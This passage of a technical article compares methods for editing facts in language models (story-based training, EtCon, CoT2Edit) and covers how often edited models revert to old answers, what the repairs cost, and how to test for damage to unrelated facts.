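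The student trained on answers alone gave the new answer to 96.6% of reworded MQuAKE questions when it answered directly, but to only 73.5% when told to reason first. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the edits being implausible. In one example, the model wrote that Japan's official language was Swedish, then that in reality it was Japanese, and answered "Japanese". On the realistic FictBio updates, the same training's score fell only from 99.4% to 97.1%. Gao and colleagues describe examples of reversion but don't count them, so the data show only that at most 26.5% of the reasoned MQuAKE answers reverted.

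Training on the teacher's reasoning raised the score from 73.5% to 96.7%, but only when a story supplied the fact. When a bare sentence replaced the story, success on reworded questions was 1.9%. The teacher's reasoning was full of remarks that the supplied fact was probably fictional but had to be accepted anyway, and the student learned this doubt together with the fact.

Some of the stories also explicitly reject the old answer. One announces that Sundar Pichai is no longer head of Google, and another calls the American origin of baseball a myth. Such stories might help a model that answers yes when asked about either the old or the new answer, though the study doesn't test this.

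### Edit-then-Consolidate

Edit-then-Consolidate, or EtCon, first appeared in December 2025 and has two stages. In the first stage, Li and colleagues fine-tune five middle or early layers on the model's own reasoning about the question, with the new answer substituted at the end. For each token they compute the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability before the edit, and minimise the average of

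−min(ρ, clip(ρ, 0.4, 1.6)),

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. Once a token is 1.6 times as probable as before, raising it further brings no gain, which limits how far one edit can move the model.

The second stage is the reinforcement learning that also rescued many FT-M and AlphaEdit edits. The model writes eight answers to each edited question at temperature 1, and each answer gets a reward

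R = 0.7 · accuracy + 0.05 · format + 0.15 · cleanliness + 0.1 · consistency,

with every component either 0 or 1. Training makes answers with an above-average reward more likely. Because it works on sampled answers, it should also reduce reversions that greedy decoding never reveals, but the study doesn't measure how often the original answer appears across repeated samples.

After 1,000 successive edits, a judge gave these success rates on reworded questions:

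| Success on reworded questions (%) | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unedited | 2.4 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, best of five other editors | 15.5 | 43.8 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, EtCon | 63.1 | 53.4 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unedited | 3.2 | 0.5 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best of five other editors | 11.5 | 3.1 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, EtCon | 60.8 | 43.2 | 63.0 |

Nearly all the visible improvement comes from the second stage. On CounterFact, the Llama model answered only 1.8% of reworded questions correctly after the first stage alone. But the second stage can't repair a broken model. AlphaEdit's edits on QAEdit had destroyed Qwen, and its score stayed at zero after the second stage.

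EtCon is a large improvement, but more than a third of reworded questions still fail, and because the judge only marks answers correct or incorrect, we can't tell how many of these failures are reversions. Some probably are, because without the cleanliness reward, success on reworded CounterFact questions fell from 53.4% to 22.4%, and the model tended to give both answers, such as "United States of America, Portugal" for a football coach's citizenship. The reward discourages such double answers, but only counting them would show whether the model still gives them.

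### CoT2Edit

*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* introduced CoT2Edit in April 2026. The method stores new facts in a list instead of in the model's weights. It trains the model once to reason from any edited fact in its prompt, first on a few thousand worked examples and then with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 more. After that, making an edit only requires adding an entry to the list. When a question arrives, a search program picks the most similar entry and adds it to the prompt.

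On CounterFact's paraphrases, it scored 89.5% with Llama3-8B and 98.9% with Qwen3-14B, while AlphaEdit scored 81.8% and 87.3%. These are pairwise scores, so a reversion rate can't be calculated from them.

The training matters, since the same Llama model with retrieval but no training scored 50.5%. The search program is the weak point, because if it misses the entry for an unusually worded question, the model answers from its old weights and will probably revert. Gao and colleagues tested RippleCoT, another method that looks facts up, on reworded MQuAKE questions. It scored 87.9% with its own search and 96.8% when they supplied the right facts. Testers of such systems should log which entry the search returned, so they can tell a failed search from a failure to use the fact.

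### What the repairs cost

Computing time varies widely, and the studies used different models and hardware:

| Repair | Model | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | Qwen3-32B | 0.26 GPU-hours per fact on MQuAKE, 0.6 on FictBio |
| Stories | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4 GPU-hours per fact on MQuAKE, 1.1 on FictBio |
| EtCon | Qwen2.5-7B | 6 seconds per edit, plus about an hour for every 15 steps of the second stage |
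| CoT2Edit | 8 to 14 billion parameters | At most 4 hours of training, once, and none per edit |

For 200 facts, the story method would take between 52 and 120 GPU-hours on Qwen3-32B. EtCon's settings list 100 steps on eight GPUs for the second stage. At the pace in the table, that is about 53 GPU-hours for 1,000 facts, or about three GPU-minutes per fact. With CoT2Edit, some of the extra time falls on users, because each answer takes 1.93 seconds, compared with 1.55 after a ROME edit.

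All three methods also make the model somewhat less accurate on unrelated facts. With EtCon, Llama lost between a fifth and a quarter of its correct answers to unrelated questions on each of the three datasets. The CoT2Edit training that made paraphrases work also made Llama worse at ignoring irrelevant edits, and its score on unrelated zsRE questions fell from 100% to 73.1%. Gao and colleagues reduced such losses by adding training questions about the same subjects whose answers the edit shouldn't change. In a version of their method trained on direct questions, this raised accuracy on other facts from 85.5% to 90.1%, and the edits held as well as before.

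An edit that spreads too far can make a model give the new answer to the wrong question. One of the models trained on stories had learned the name of an invented president of the Dominican Republic. When asked who leads the country that the band The Fireballs came from, it correctly identified the United States, but then switched to the Dominican Republic and gave the invented president's name.

To check whether a repair has damaged other facts, a tester can add two questions per edit, one about the same subject and one about a similar subject, and compare the answers with the unedited model's. For the Darrieux edit, these could be "What was Danielle Darrieux's profession?" and "What was Jean Gabin's mother tongue?" The share of answers that change measures general damage, and the share that change to "English" measures how far the edit has spread. If a repair cuts reversion from 22% to 4%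 but the model then gives English as the mother tongue of a third of French actors, the edit is worse than before.

The repaired model then has to go through the whole test again, with wordings that the repair didn't use. Patil and colleagues' defence with five paraphrases worked only against those same five. The tester should also set aside some facts, perhaps 50 of the 200, before looking at any results. Someone who tries several repairs and keeps the one with the lowest reversion rate is partly choosing the luckiest, so its true rate can only be estimated from facts that played no part in the choice.
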